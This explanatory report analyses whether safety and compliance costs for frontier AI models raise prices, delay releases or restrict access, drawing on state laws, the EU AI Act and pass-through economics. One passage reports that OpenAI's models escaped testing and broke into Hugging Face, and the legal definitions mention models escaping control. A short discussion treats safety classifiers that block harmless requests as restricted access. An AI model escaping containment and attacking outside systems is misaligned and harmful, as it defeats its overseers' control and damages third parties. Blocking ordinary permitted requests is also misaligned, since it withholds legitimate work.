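# Do safety and compliance costs for frontier AI raise prices, delay releases or restrict access?

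## The question and how frontier AI is sold, tested and regulated

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Few companies build them. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, counted five to ten such firms in the United States and put the cost of producing a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. These firms also pay to test their models for dangerous abilities, block harmful requests, prepare for lawsuits and satisfy regulators. People disagree about whether the firms' shareholders absorb these extra costs or users face higher prices, later releases or limits on who may use the strongest models.

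Critics of regulation expect users and small companies to bear the costs. The Washington Examiner's *The high price of regulating AI* argues that broad AI statutes push costs onto "entrepreneurs and consumers who cannot lobby their way around them". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) objects in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that many state bills burden even small developers with no ties to those states. If such developers give up, only a few large companies will have the best models. Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) cites industry estimates that compliance adds about 17 percent to the cost of AI systems.

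Defenders of safety laws answer that compliance costs are trivial compared with training costs, which can reach hundreds of millions of dollars. The American Enterprise Institute accuses them of understating compliance costs, but its own analysis gives them some support, estimating that New York's frontier law would require roughly one full-time employee in the first year. The institute got this estimate by asking language models to read the act.

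The two sides are partly talking about different laws. Fortune's examples are hiring tools that must satisfy rules in California, Colorado and New York City at once, and those rules bind any business that uses AI for hiring decisions. The AEI estimate concerns a statute that covers only frontier developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a trade-off in which rules on models concentrate the burden on developers and leave users free, while rules on uses burden users first but can also hurt developers by deterring customers. Both sides also argue mostly about the size of the cost, although the kind of cost matters at least as much for prices.

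### How models reach users

Most people use a frontier model through an app subscription, with a flat monthly fee and usually a cap on use. Businesses more often connect their own software to the model through a programming interface and pay by the token, a small piece of text. Developers quote prices per million tokens and charge a higher rate for the text the model produces than for the text it receives. These are list prices, and large customers may pay less through discounts or private contracts.

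Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, for anyone to download and run on their own or rented computers. The developer may then earn nothing from each use.

A rise in a per-token rate is public, but a subscription seller can make each unit of use more expensive without changing the monthly fee by tightening the usage cap. A developer that offers downloadable weights cannot screen requests after release, and whoever runs the model can remove its safeguards, so the developer has to do nearly all of its safety work before release. Publishing weights does not avoid the California law discussed below, because the law's definition of "deploy" includes making a model available to others for modification or copying, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

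### Four costs and three outcomes

The first cost is testing before release. Developers pay for the staff, computing and outside evaluators needed to find out whether a model can, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. This is a fixed cost, meaning it does not depend on how much the developer sells.

Other safeguards run on each use. A safeguard classifier, for example, is a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Each check uses computing power, which adds to marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit. The classifier also sometimes blocks a harmless request (a false positive). The user then gets either a refusal or a fallback, which is an answer from a less capable model. Both leave the user worse off, but this loss doesn't appear in anyone's accounts.

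Legal claims are another expected cost, equal to the chance of a claim multiplied by its likely size, plus spending on lawyers and insurance. Part of this cost grows with use, because more users mean more possible claimants, and the rest does not.

The cost of lost time is the hardest to see because no one bills the company for it. If a company waits 30 days to release a model that would bring in $10 million a day, it forgoes up to $300 million in sales over that period. The true loss is probably smaller because the company keeps selling its older model, but it may be larger if customers leave for a rival and stay there.

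Safety and compliance costs can lead to higher prices, delayed releases or restricted access. A delay may be worldwide, or it may be a launch lag, where one country gets the product later than another. Restricted access includes trusted access schemes, in which vetted users get a stronger or less restricted model than the public. These outcomes can substitute for one another. For example, a company that gives a new model to fifty selected organisations in April and to everyone in June has delayed it for most people and restricted access for two months. The price may not change, so price lists alone would not show these effects.

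A very large cost can also leave prices unchanged. Suppose a company has 10 million subscribers who pay $20 a month and cost $12 each to serve. It makes $80 million a month before fixed costs. At $21 it would lose 12 percent of its subscribers and make $79.2 million, so it charges $20. A $50 million testing bill would reduce those figures to $30 million and $29.2 million for the month. Because the bill is the same at either price, $20 would still be more profitable.

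Suppose instead that new safeguards add $2 to the cost of serving each subscriber. The old price now yields $60 million and the higher price yields $61.6 million, so the company raises its price. Economists call the rise in price for each dollar added to marginal cost the pass-through rate, which here is 50 cents. Fixed costs can still affect prices indirectly if they are high enough to keep a competitor or a model off the market.

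### What the laws require

Four laws matter most. California's and the European Union's bind developers in December 2026, and the other two take effect in stages from January 2027.

| Law | Who must comply | Main duties | Position in December 2026 | Maximum fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | Public safety framework, report with each release, incident reports within 15 days | In force since 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
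| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds | Similar, with a more detailed framework, incident reports within 72 hours, registration and fees | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds | Similar, with 72-hour incident reports, registration and fees, and a yearly independent audit | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
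| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, with exceptions either way | Risk assessment and mitigation, security, incident reports | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The three state laws share a template, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and follow it. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without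 meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. The developer must also summarise its risk assessments in a report for each new model and, every three months, send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from models it uses internally.

These duties already apply in California. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) lists the provisions that start in 2027, which apply to the state itself and mainly require annual reports on incidents and whistleblower disclosures.

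The California law's rules on timing and small firms are relevant to the critics' case. A developer must publish its report "before, or concurrently with" release, so the law imposes no waiting period and doesn't require a regulator's approval. New York and Illinois use the same wording. In California, a frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue must still publish a short report of basic facts about each model and disclose serious incidents, but the civil penalty applies only to large developers. None of the three laws covers a start-up that builds on someone else's model without training a frontier model of its own.

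New York and Illinois also impose some direct charges. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, large developers must file a disclosure statement and share the running costs of the office that oversees them. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a similar filing and fee, as well as an audit from 2028.

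The audit is the most substantial new demand in any of the state laws. According to a comparison of the laws by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the auditor checks only whether the developer followed the required procedures, not whether its models are safe. The Disruptive Competition Project, a technology-industry publication, objected to a similar proposal in New York, arguing that permanent audits create rigid costs with no demonstrable gain in safety. New York dropped the proposal. In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Latham & Watkins expects the requirements for both expertise and independence to significantly reduce the number of eligible auditors in Illinois at first.

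Lawyers disagree somewhat about whether the California, New York and Illinois laws each impose a separate set of costs. Wiley Rein calls New York's law another unique state standard. Latham & Watkins tells developers who already comply in California and New York that Illinois will require no significant new spending for more than a year. The text of the laws seems to fit Latham & Watkins's view better. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day limit, and one framework can serve all three states if it is detailed enough for New York.

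The European threshold is a tenth of the American one, and the European AI Office can exempt a model above it or designate one below it. The European rules also cover harmful manipulation, which the state laws leave out. The Code of Practice explains how to comply. Signing it is voluntary, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed. Meta declined and must show by other means that it complies. Signatories send the AI Office a safety report before they put a model on the European market. The Code also recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days with a model before release. A developer that had planned a shorter test would have to start earlier or launch later.

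California and the EU differ far more in their fines than in the duties they impose. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold. Amendments cut that maximum from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the maximum for a company with $10 billion in turnover would be $300 million, or 3 percent.

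No federal statute covers the same issues. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up a voluntary review in which the government examines AI models before their public release. A bipartisan draft bill in Congress would override state laws on AI model development for three years, but Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that no one has formally introduced it.

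### What the law adds to voluntary safety work

Developers tested their models and published safety frameworks before any of these laws existed. Twenty companies had signed voluntary safety commitments in Seoul in 2024. California's legislature found in SB 53 that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. New York's act contains nearly the same finding. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that the strictest state bills failed and that the modest ones, which mirror existing industry practice, became law.

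The cost of regulation is the difference between what a company spends under the law and what it would have spent without it, so it is smaller than the cost of safety. The leading companies would probably have done most of their testing before release anyway. The state laws clearly add reporting deadlines, quarterly summaries, whistleblower procedures, registration fees and, from 2028, the audit. They add more for a developer that had been doing little safety work.

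The amount is hard to determine because the laws let companies set much of their own standard. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as letting developers design their own risk practices while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. SB 53 doesn't prescribe a particular test, but a company can be fined for breaking its own published framework, which turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes this as a strength because it holds developers to their safety commitments. It might also lead a cautious legal department to promise less.

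What developers would spend on safety without regulation also changes over time. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the request came after OpenAI's own models had escaped testing and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After an incident like that, a developer would very likely spend more on containment even if no law required it.

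The same problem arises with safeguards applied to each use, such as classifiers, which none of the three state laws mentions. If a classifier blocks a biologist's harmless question, a safety measure has restricted the biologist's access. Whether the restriction is also an effect of regulation depends on whether the company would have run the classifier without regulation.

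## What economic theory predicts about prices, delay and access

The 50-cent pass-through rate in the subscription example results from the numbers assumed there. In a real market, the rate depends on how many firms compete, how buyers react to a higher price and whether each extra unit costs more to supply than the last. Economists developed much of this theory by studying taxes, because a $1 tax on each unit sold affects a seller the same way as a $1 rise in marginal cost.

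### The pass-through rate

*Pass-through as an Economic Tool* (Weyl and Fabinger, 2012; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2013) derived a formula for the pass-through rate that covers monopoly, perfect competition and most of the standard cases between them. The formula reduces to n/(n + 1) if marginal cost is constant, demand is a straight line and n equal firms compete in quantities. Competing in quantities means each firm decides how much to sell, taking its rivals' sales as given, and the price settles where buyers take the whole amount. Under these assumptions, a monopoly passes on half of a cost increase, three firms pass on three quarters and ten firms pass on about 91 percent.

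In a hypothetical market, demand is P = 16 − Q, where P is the price in dollars of one unit (a million tokens) and Q is total sales in millions of units. Each unit costs $4 to supply. A firm selling q million units expands until the price of one more unit, minus the revenue it loses because that sale lowers the price of its other units, equals $4. This gives 16 − Q − q = 4, so each of n equal firms sells 12/(n + 1) million units. A monopoly sells 6 million units at $10, while three firms sell 3 million each at $7.

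Now suppose that safeguards add $1 to marginal cost. The monopoly price rises to $10.50 and the three-firm price to $7.75.

| Firms | Price at a marginal cost of $4 | Price at a marginal cost of $5 | Pass-through rate | Profit per firm before fixed costs, at $4 | The same, at $5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $10.00 | $10.50 | 0.50 | $36.0 million | $30.3 million |
| 2 | $8.00 | $8.67 | 0.67 | $16.0 million | $13.4 million |
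| 3 | $7.00 | $7.75 | 0.75 | $9.0 million | $7.6 million |

Competition keeps prices low but puts more of any cost increase on buyers. With three competing firms, buyers bear 60 percent of the combined loss to buyers and firms, compared with a third under monopoly. Buyers' loss includes both the higher price and the purchases they give up.

This assumes that every firm faces the extra dollar. If only one does, its rivals limit how far it can raise its price. When firms compete in quantities, the pass-through rate for one firm's cost increase is the industry-wide rate divided by the number of firms, according to RBB Economics' *Cost pass-through* (2014), a review written for the UK's Office of Fair Trading. So if one of the three firms adopts the safeguards alone, the price rises by only 25 cents. That firm's profit falls from $9 million to $5.1 million, and each rival's rises to $10.6 million.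 If all three adopt them, each earns $7.6 million. A developer that intends to run costly safeguards anyway therefore has a commercial reason to want a law that binds its competitors too.

The market for frontier models can be fairly approximated as having three firms. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of token prices, found that the standard index of market concentration, the sum of squared market shares in percent, fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years. Those values are equivalent to 2.2 and 4.8 equal firms, for which the straight-line formula gives pass-through rates of 0.69 and 0.83. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) found that three developers each had more than 5 percent of paid revenue on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software companies buy access to many developers' models.

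When people use a model through another company's app, the developer's costs pass through two companies before reaching them. Pass-through rates multiply along a supply chain, as RBB Economics explains. If the developer passes on 75 cents of a dollar in costs and the app company passes on half of that, the user pays about 38 cents.

### Why the rate can exceed one

Straight-line demand is a convenience, and the answer is very sensitive to it. For constant marginal cost the more general formula is

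pass-through rate = 1 / (1 + θ(1 + E))

Here θ measures market power, from 0 under perfect competition to 1 under monopoly, and equals 1/n when n firms compete by choosing quantities. E measures the curvature of demand. It is zero when demand is a straight line and negative when sales fall more and more slowly as the price rises. If E is below −1, the rate exceeds one.

A seller that raises its price loses its least committed customers first. If the remaining ones care much less about price, a further rise loses few sales, so the seller raises its price by more than its cost rose. RBB Economics gives the example of a monopoly facing buyers who always cut their purchases by about 2 percent when the price rises by 1 percent. The monopoly charges twice its marginal cost, so when the cost goes from 3 to 4, the price goes from 6 to 8. Three firms facing the same buyers would raise the price by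 $1.20 for each extra dollar of cost. More competition lowers the pass-through rate towards one in this case, but raises it when demand is a straight line.

The shape of the demand curve for AI is largely guesswork. Weyl and Fabinger suggest that pass-through will be high for products that some buyers value far more than others, and low for products that save everybody about the same amount. Frontier models look more like the first kind. *State of AI* (2026), a study of use on OpenRouter, describes businesses that pay high prices for critical work alongside hobbyists who switch to whatever is cheap.

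The equations of Zhang and colleagues support the same conclusion, although they did not set out to measure pass-through. In their model, a developer's percentage margin stays the same as long as market shares do. At the median gross margin they observed, 73 percent, the price is 3.7 times marginal cost, so an extra dollar of that cost would add $3.70 to the price. The straight-line formula gives 75 cents for the same number of firms. Nearly all of the difference comes from the assumed shape of demand. RBB Economics warns that choosing a demand curve largely determines the pass-through rate.

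Frontier Economics' *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance* (2023), written for the UK government, found no studies of pass-through for AI or even for high-tech products more broadly, and assumed a pass-through rate of one half.

Scarce computing has the opposite effect. Ritz (2023), in *Does competition increase pass-through?*, shows that if marginal cost rises even modestly with output, stronger competition lowers the pass-through rate. The extreme case is a seller that has run out of chips. If each of the three firms has enough chips for only 2 million units, they sell all 6 million at $10. If safeguards add $1 per unit in staff and licence fees, the price stays at $10 and the firms absorb the whole dollar. But if the safeguards take up a twentieth of the chips, sales fall to 5.7 million units and the price rises to $10.30. In a shortage, the computing that a classifier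 uses affects the price more than its cost in dollars does.

Timing makes these effects harder to detect. Developers set a model's price at launch and seldom change it, so a cost increase would mostly show up in the price of the next model.

### Fixed costs and firms that leave

As in the subscription example, a fixed cost does not change the most profitable price. If each of the three firms must spend $5 million on testing, each still charges $7 but keeps $4 million instead of $9 million.

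Real companies may not set prices as the theory predicts. An economist testifying in the Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Merchant Interchange Fee Umbrella Proceedings* (2024), a UK dispute over card fees, argued that how much of the fees shops passed on would depend on whether they treated them as fixed or variable costs when setting prices. A developer that sets prices by adding a margin to its average total cost would pass on the cost of testing, even if this reduced its profit.

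*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* reports that a model with a 10 percent higher training cost tends to have a price about 4 percent higher. This does not show that developers pass on fixed costs, because more expensive training usually produces a better model, for which buyers will pay more. Spending more on the same safety tests does not make a model more capable, so the same relationship may not hold for safety costs.

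Fixed costs raise prices mainly by driving firms out of the market, because they don't add to the cost of serving each buyer. Suppose three firms would each earn $9 million before fixed costs, while two would each earn $16 million. If each firm's fixed cost is between those amounts, only two can stay in business, and the price rises from $7 to $8 per unit.

Since developers already have large fixed costs, a small additional cost can push a firm out of the market. Suppose training costs each firm $8 million. A compliance bill of $500,000 changes nothing, but a bill of $1.5 million raises the total to $9.5 million, and one firm leaves. Defenders of safety laws reply to critics that compliance is cheap compared with training, but this does not fully answer them, because whether a firm leaves depends on how the bill compares with the profit it has left after training. For the weakest firm in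 the market, that profit may be very small.

In this example, each of the two surviving companies made $1 million before the rule, after paying for training, and makes $6.5 million after it. A company can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule drives a competitor out of the market, which is the core of the argument that regulation protects large incumbents.

The argument that compliance costs protect incumbents requires the rule to apply to the weaker firm. Most duties in the three state laws fall only on developers with large revenues, so a small challenger avoids most of the cost that would otherwise push it out of the market. The European threshold has no revenue test, so a well-funded newcomer could cross it before it had many customers. The argument is therefore stronger against the European rules than the state laws, though the AI Office's power to exempt a model weakens it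 somewhat.

Frontier Economics modelled which firms would leave the market under broader rules that would cover ordinary AI companies. It estimated that complying with a high-risk regime would cost about £68,000 for a small firm with two products and £283,000 for a large firm with ten. The model assumed that every firm would pass half of this cost to customers and stay in the market if its profit exceeded the other half. With an assumed profit margin of 10 percent, a small high-risk firm needed revenue of about £340,000 to survive, and small firms left in the greatest numbers. But the cost depended on the number of products rather than on sales, so by the logic above, most of it would not have reached prices until firms began to leave. The model therefore probably overstates the immediate effect on prices and understates the number of exits.

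A rise in marginal cost can also push firms out of the market. With the extra dollar for safeguards, each of the three firms earns $7.6 million before fixed costs, which no longer covers the $8 million cost of training. One firm leaves, and the remaining two charge $8.67. In the long run, the $1 increase in cost raises the price by $1.67 from its original $7, even with straight-line demand.

### What lost time costs

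Fixed costs can delay releases without changing prices. Zhang and colleagues model a developer whose technology improves steadily and who pays a fixed amount for evaluation, safety work and setup each time it releases a version. The developer waits until the improvement justifies that cost, so a higher cost per release makes releases less frequent and the improvement in each one larger.

The effect in their model is small for a rich developer, because only the interest on the cost matters. At a 10 percent interest rate, $20 million of safety work counts the same as $2 million a year of lost profit. But the model assumes that the gain from a release lasts and that rivals' behavior stays fixed. A developer that has only a few months to recover the money would be more reluctant to release small improvements.

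A delay to a finished model costs more. Suppose a developer would lead the market for 180 days before a rival launches something better. If a review delays the release by 18 days and the rival's launch date does not change, the developer loses a tenth of its lead.

A tenth probably understates the lost revenue, because early days tend to bring in more than late ones. Zhang and colleagues found that the revenue share of a frontier version on OpenRouter halves within twelve weeks, and that newer rival versions take about four fifths of what it loses. If the share declines steadily at that pace, the first 18 days bring in about 18 percent of the revenue from the first 180. Allowing for growth in leading developers' sales lowers that to about 13 percent. Both figures ignore the weeks that customers take to adopt a new model. They are also based on buyers who can switch easily, while large companies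 with long contracts move more slowly.

For a model with large sales, the delay caused by a $1 million test could easily cost the developer far more than the test itself. The test causes no delay if it runs alongside other launch work and finishes before that work does.

The effect of a delay, like that of a marginal cost, also depends on who else bears it. If a review holds back every developer by 18 days, each keeps its 180-day lead, and the main losers are users, who get every model 18 days later. If it holds back only domestic developers, foreign ones gain 18 days on them.

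### When an uncertain wait costs more than a known one

A developer that knows it will wait 18 days can book servers, schedule its announcement and promise customers a release date. A developer with an even chance of waiting 0 or 36 days has the same average wait but cannot plan for it. If it rents servers for the earlier date, they may sit idle for 36 days.

Apart from its effect on planning, an uncertain delay costs more than a certain delay of the same average length only if long waits do disproportionate damage. Suppose each day of delay costs a developer $3 million, and the developer loses another $100 million if a rival launches first. If the rival will launch on day 30, a certain 18-day wait costs $54 million. An even chance of no wait or a 36-day wait costs $104 million on average, because the 36-day wait costs $208 million. But if the rival will launch on day 10, the certain wait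 costs $154 million because the rival always launches first, while the uncertain wait still costs $104 million on average.

The possibility that a regulator will refuse approval is more serious than a known delay, because it can stop a project before it starts. Consider a model that costs $500 million to develop and would earn $600 million. A known delay that reduces earnings by a tenth leaves $540 million, so the developer still goes ahead. A one-in-five chance of refusal reduces expected earnings to $480 million, which is less than the development cost, so the developer does not start. None of the three state laws creates this risk directly, since none requires a regulator's approval.

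Small firms seem to be the most sensitive to uncertainty, though the evidence comes from outside AI. Frontier Economics relied on a study of Spanish companies that measured policy uncertainty with an index based on newspaper articles. A one-point rise in the index was associated with a fall of 4.7 percentage points in the investment rate of small and medium-sized firms, and with no clear change among large ones. The British index rose by 0.19 points in the month when the EU's data protection law took effect. Frontier Economics assumed that a new AI regulator would raise the index by the same amount for two years, which implies a fall of about 0.9 points from an investment rate of 13 to 16 percent. One month's movement in a newspaper index is weak evidence for that figure. The difference between small and large firms is more useful, and it suggests that uncertainty would deter start-ups well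 before it changed the plans of a company that already spends billions.

### Liability as a marginal cost

If harm rises with use, expected liability works like a tax on each unit. Suppose every million tokens carries a one-in-ten-million chance of a $10 million claim, which adds an expected cost of $1 per million tokens. With three firms, marginal cost rises from $4 to $5 and the price rises from $7 to $7.75, as with the safeguards.

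Liability also gives developers a reason to pay for safeguards that no law requires. Suppose a classifier costs 40 cents per unit and prevents 70 percent of the claims. The firm's extra cost falls from the original dollar to 70 cents, with 40 cents for the classifier and 30 cents for the remaining liability. In this example, the safeguard reduces the price increase from 75 cents to about 53.

This reasoning applies when the risk is spread evenly over all use. If one request in a hundred carries the whole risk, the expected liability on those requests is $100 per unit, and no buyer in the example would pay more than $16. The developer will refuse such requests if it can recognise them, and the price for everyone else will rise only by the cost of the classifier that identifies them. Developers therefore tend to restrict access when risk is concentrated and to raise prices when it is evenly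 spread.

Some expected liability is a fixed cost that does not grow with use. For example, a model that escapes during testing can cause damage before it has any customers. Very large claims may also affect a developer's decisions less than their size suggests, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns. If a disaster would cost $100 billion and the developer could pay only $10 billion, the developer has a financial reason to count only a tenth of the harm.

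Fines differ in the same way. California's maximum is a flat amount, so it behaves like a fixed cost, while the European maximum grows with revenue. A developer that expected a one-in-ten chance of paying the full 3 percent of revenue in a given year would in effect face a 0.3 percent revenue tax. In the three-firm market, that would raise the $7 price by just under a cent.

### Why a seller may offer two versions

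Developers can have purely commercial reasons to restrict a model. *Monopoly and Product Quality* (Mussa and Rosen, 1978) gives the classic account of why a seller might offer a deliberately worse product. Some buyers value quality much more than others, and the seller often cannot tell them apart. A cheaper, worse version attracts the buyers who care less about quality, and the seller can then charge the others more for the better version.

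Suppose 100 ordinary users would pay $20 a month for an unrestricted model, or $18 for one that refuses questions about hacking, which they rarely ask. Twenty security companies would pay $100 for the unrestricted model and $30 for the restricted one. If the seller offers only the unrestricted model, its best price is $20 and it takes in $2,400 a month. If it offers both, it can charge $18 for the restricted version and up to $88 for the unrestricted one, which raises its revenue to $3,560. At any price above $88, the security companies would buy the restricted version instead.

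The restriction has raised revenue by almost half without preventing any harm. A restricted public version is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that safety costs are limiting access. The terms of sale are better evidence. A seller that restricts the public version only to charge some buyers more will sell the unrestricted version to anyone who pays, but a seller worried about misuse will refuse paying customers who fail its checks.

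Restrictions can also drive customers away. In *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026), each buyer pays nothing for a model below their minimum quality. A biologist whose harmless questions keep triggering a classifier might then cancel instead of asking for a discount. That risk gives the developer a reason to reduce false positives or offer the biologist trusted access.

Price and access can change together, so studying either alone can mislead. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a developer that chooses both its fee and its openness, meaning the information, tools and rights it gives to companies that build on its model. The developer expects a rival to arrive later. Under some conditions, it charges a low fee at first so that customers gain experience with its model and stay. A government subsidy for each use can disrupt this strategy,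 leading the developer to raise its fee by more than the subsidy and become less open, which leaves customers worse off. Requiring full openness can also lead it to raise the fee. Current laws require much less disclosure, so this result identifies a possible side effect but does not predict what those laws will do.

### The reply that rules raise demand

If rules make people trust AI more, people may buy more of it or pay more for it. Defenders of regulation can cite this benefit, which the calculations so far leave out.

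If safeguards in the three-firm market add $1 to marginal cost and make each unit worth $1 more to its buyer, the price rises from $7 to $8, while sales stay at 9 million units and profits at $9 million per firm. The price rises more than it did without the gain in trust, but nobody is worse off, because buyers pay $1 more for something worth $1 more to them. A price increase after a new rule therefore does not by itself show that the rule hurt buyers.

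The available estimates of the trust effect are much smaller. Frontier Economics calculated that people's intention to buy AI products would rise by 0.38 percent under a central regulator and by 0.81 percent under rules enforced by existing sector regulators. If sales at every price rose by 0.81 percent, the extra profit would pay for safeguards that added about 5 cents to a marginal cost of $4.

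These numbers are guesses based on interviews and a study of online shopping, as Frontier Economics largely acknowledges. The consultancy assumed that transparency rules would raise trust by half a point on a five-point scale, and that formal assessments of high-risk systems would not raise it at all, because most people would never hear of them. The general public may not hear of the yearly audit in Illinois either. Corporate customers might respond more strongly, because they can read an audit report before signing a contract.

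## Estimates of what compliance and safeguards cost developers

The figures of $5 million for testing and $1 for the safeguard in the three-firm market were invented. Real estimates exist for both kinds of cost, but most are rough, and some of the most quoted are for companies that have never trained a frontier model.

### The bill for one model

The nonprofit The Future Society published an early estimate, *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), during the final negotiations on the European law. The memo estimated compliance costs as a share of the total investment needed to build a model, including chips, other hardware, energy and a year of salaries. The share was 0.07 percent for a model trained with 10^26 operations, 0.22 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1.34 percent for a model trained with 10^24 operations.

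| Training operations | Total investment | Internal evaluation | Outside evaluation | Documentation and quality management | Compliance bill | Share of investment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^24 | €61 million | €363,000 | €101,000 | €360,000 | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €234 million | €483,000 | €138,000 | €360,000 | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| GPT-4 (about 2 × 10^25) | €457 million | €508,000 | €161,000 | €360,000 | €1.0 million | 0.22% |
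| 10^26 | €1,993 million | €644,000 | €410,000 | €360,000 | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

The Future Society assumed that the internal work would take five extra staff three months at San Francisco salaries. Three are legal or operations officers, and two are researchers who attack the model to find its weaknesses. It assumed this work would take a third longer for each tenfold increase in the computing used for training. It priced outside experts at $3,000 a day for ten days a month, over one month for most models and three months for the largest. It also allowed for the chance that a model fails its first evaluation, which it put at 10 percent for the smallest models and 90 percent for the largest.

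The percentages look tiny partly because the investment is so large. The Future Society counted the full purchase price of the chips, about 25,000 of them at $12,500 each for GPT-4, although a developer can use them again for its next model. It did so because cloud companies often had too few chips in one place, so developers had to find the capital to buy their own. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) cites a much lower figure of roughly $100 million for training a model with 10^26 operations in 2023. The €1.4 million cost is about 1.5 percent of that, or some twenty times the share in the memo.

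The cost estimate is also uncertain because it is based on Article 28b of the European Parliament's June 2023 draft, which never became law. The Future Society chose that draft because it was the strictest version under negotiation, and treated the result as an upper bound. But the estimate covers only evaluations, documentation and quality management, while the rules now in force also require incident reports and model security.

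The estimate covers only salaries and fees, so it leaves out the computing used in tests. It also leaves out lost time, which could easily be the bigger omission. The model in the earlier example, which brings in $10 million a day, would earn more than the entire compliance bill in four hours. American environmental reviews show that a modest bill can come with a long delay. O'Keefe and Frazier cite a federal estimate that the average environmental impact statement cost between $250,000 and $2 million and took 1,675 days.

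The memo's conclusion seems safe for staff and paperwork costs alone. If those costs were ten times the estimate, they would still be only 0.7 percent of the investment in a model trained with 10^26 operations, or 15 percent of the lower $100 million figure. A 15 percent share would matter to a weak firm, but the estimate would have to be far too low for costs to reach that level. Compliance takes a larger share of the investment in smaller models because its cost falls much less than the investment does. However, a model trained with 10^24 operations normally falls below both the American and the European thresholds.

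### Hours of paperwork

More recent estimates are mostly in hours of work. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US*, an analysis for the American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart (2025) compared official estimates for three sets of rules with estimates from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. He asked each chatbot to act as a compliance officer and estimate the time its company would need to comply.

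Two of the three are California privacy rules, which could apply to up to 52,326 businesses. The official estimate for the privacy risk assessments was 120 hours in the first year. ChatGPT's estimates ranged from 90 to 250 hours, and Claude's and Grok's ranged from 400 to 580.

Only the third rule concerned frontier developers. The Biden administration proposed that companies with the most advanced models or the largest computing clusters report to the Commerce Department every quarter. The department expected this to take 5,000 hours a year in total, for at most fifteen companies. Rinehart divides the total by that maximum to get 333 hours per company, compared with estimates of 280 from ChatGPT, 380 from Grok and 1,140 from Claude. Dividing instead by the five to ten frontier firms that Ball and Ramakrishnan counted gives 500 to 1,000 hours each, so the choice to divide by fifteen could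 explain much of the gap between Claude's estimate and the department's.

Even the highest of these estimates is small for a frontier developer. At $100.61 an hour, the rate California's economists used for lawyers, 1,140 hours would cost about $115,000. Three industry groups told the department that 5,000 hours was far too low. The chief executive of a cryptocurrency payments company suggested $570,000 to $815,500 a year for each firm, which is still less than the cost in the 2023 memo. All these figures cover reporting but not the tests whose results would be reported.

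The official estimates and the chatbots' answers both deserve little confidence. Official estimates often rest on the analyst's personal judgment. Rinehart cites a congressional watchdog's review of 200 federal paperwork estimates, which found one too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours. The chatbots' answers weren't based on timesheets or invoices either, and those for the Commerce Department rule differ by a factor of four. Rinehart concludes that the chatbots consistently predicted much higher costs than the official sources, but ChatGPT's first-year figure for that rule was below the official one. The institute's staffing estimate for New York's law has the same weakness.

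His ten-year totals also appear to contain an arithmetic error. He puts the cost of the Californian risk assessments at $4 billion to $7 billion over a decade, but the official figures he quotes, $207 million in the first year and $31 million to $62 million in each later year, add up to less than $0.8 billion. His total for the state's rule on automated decisions is also about ten times too high.

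### Where the 17 percent comes from

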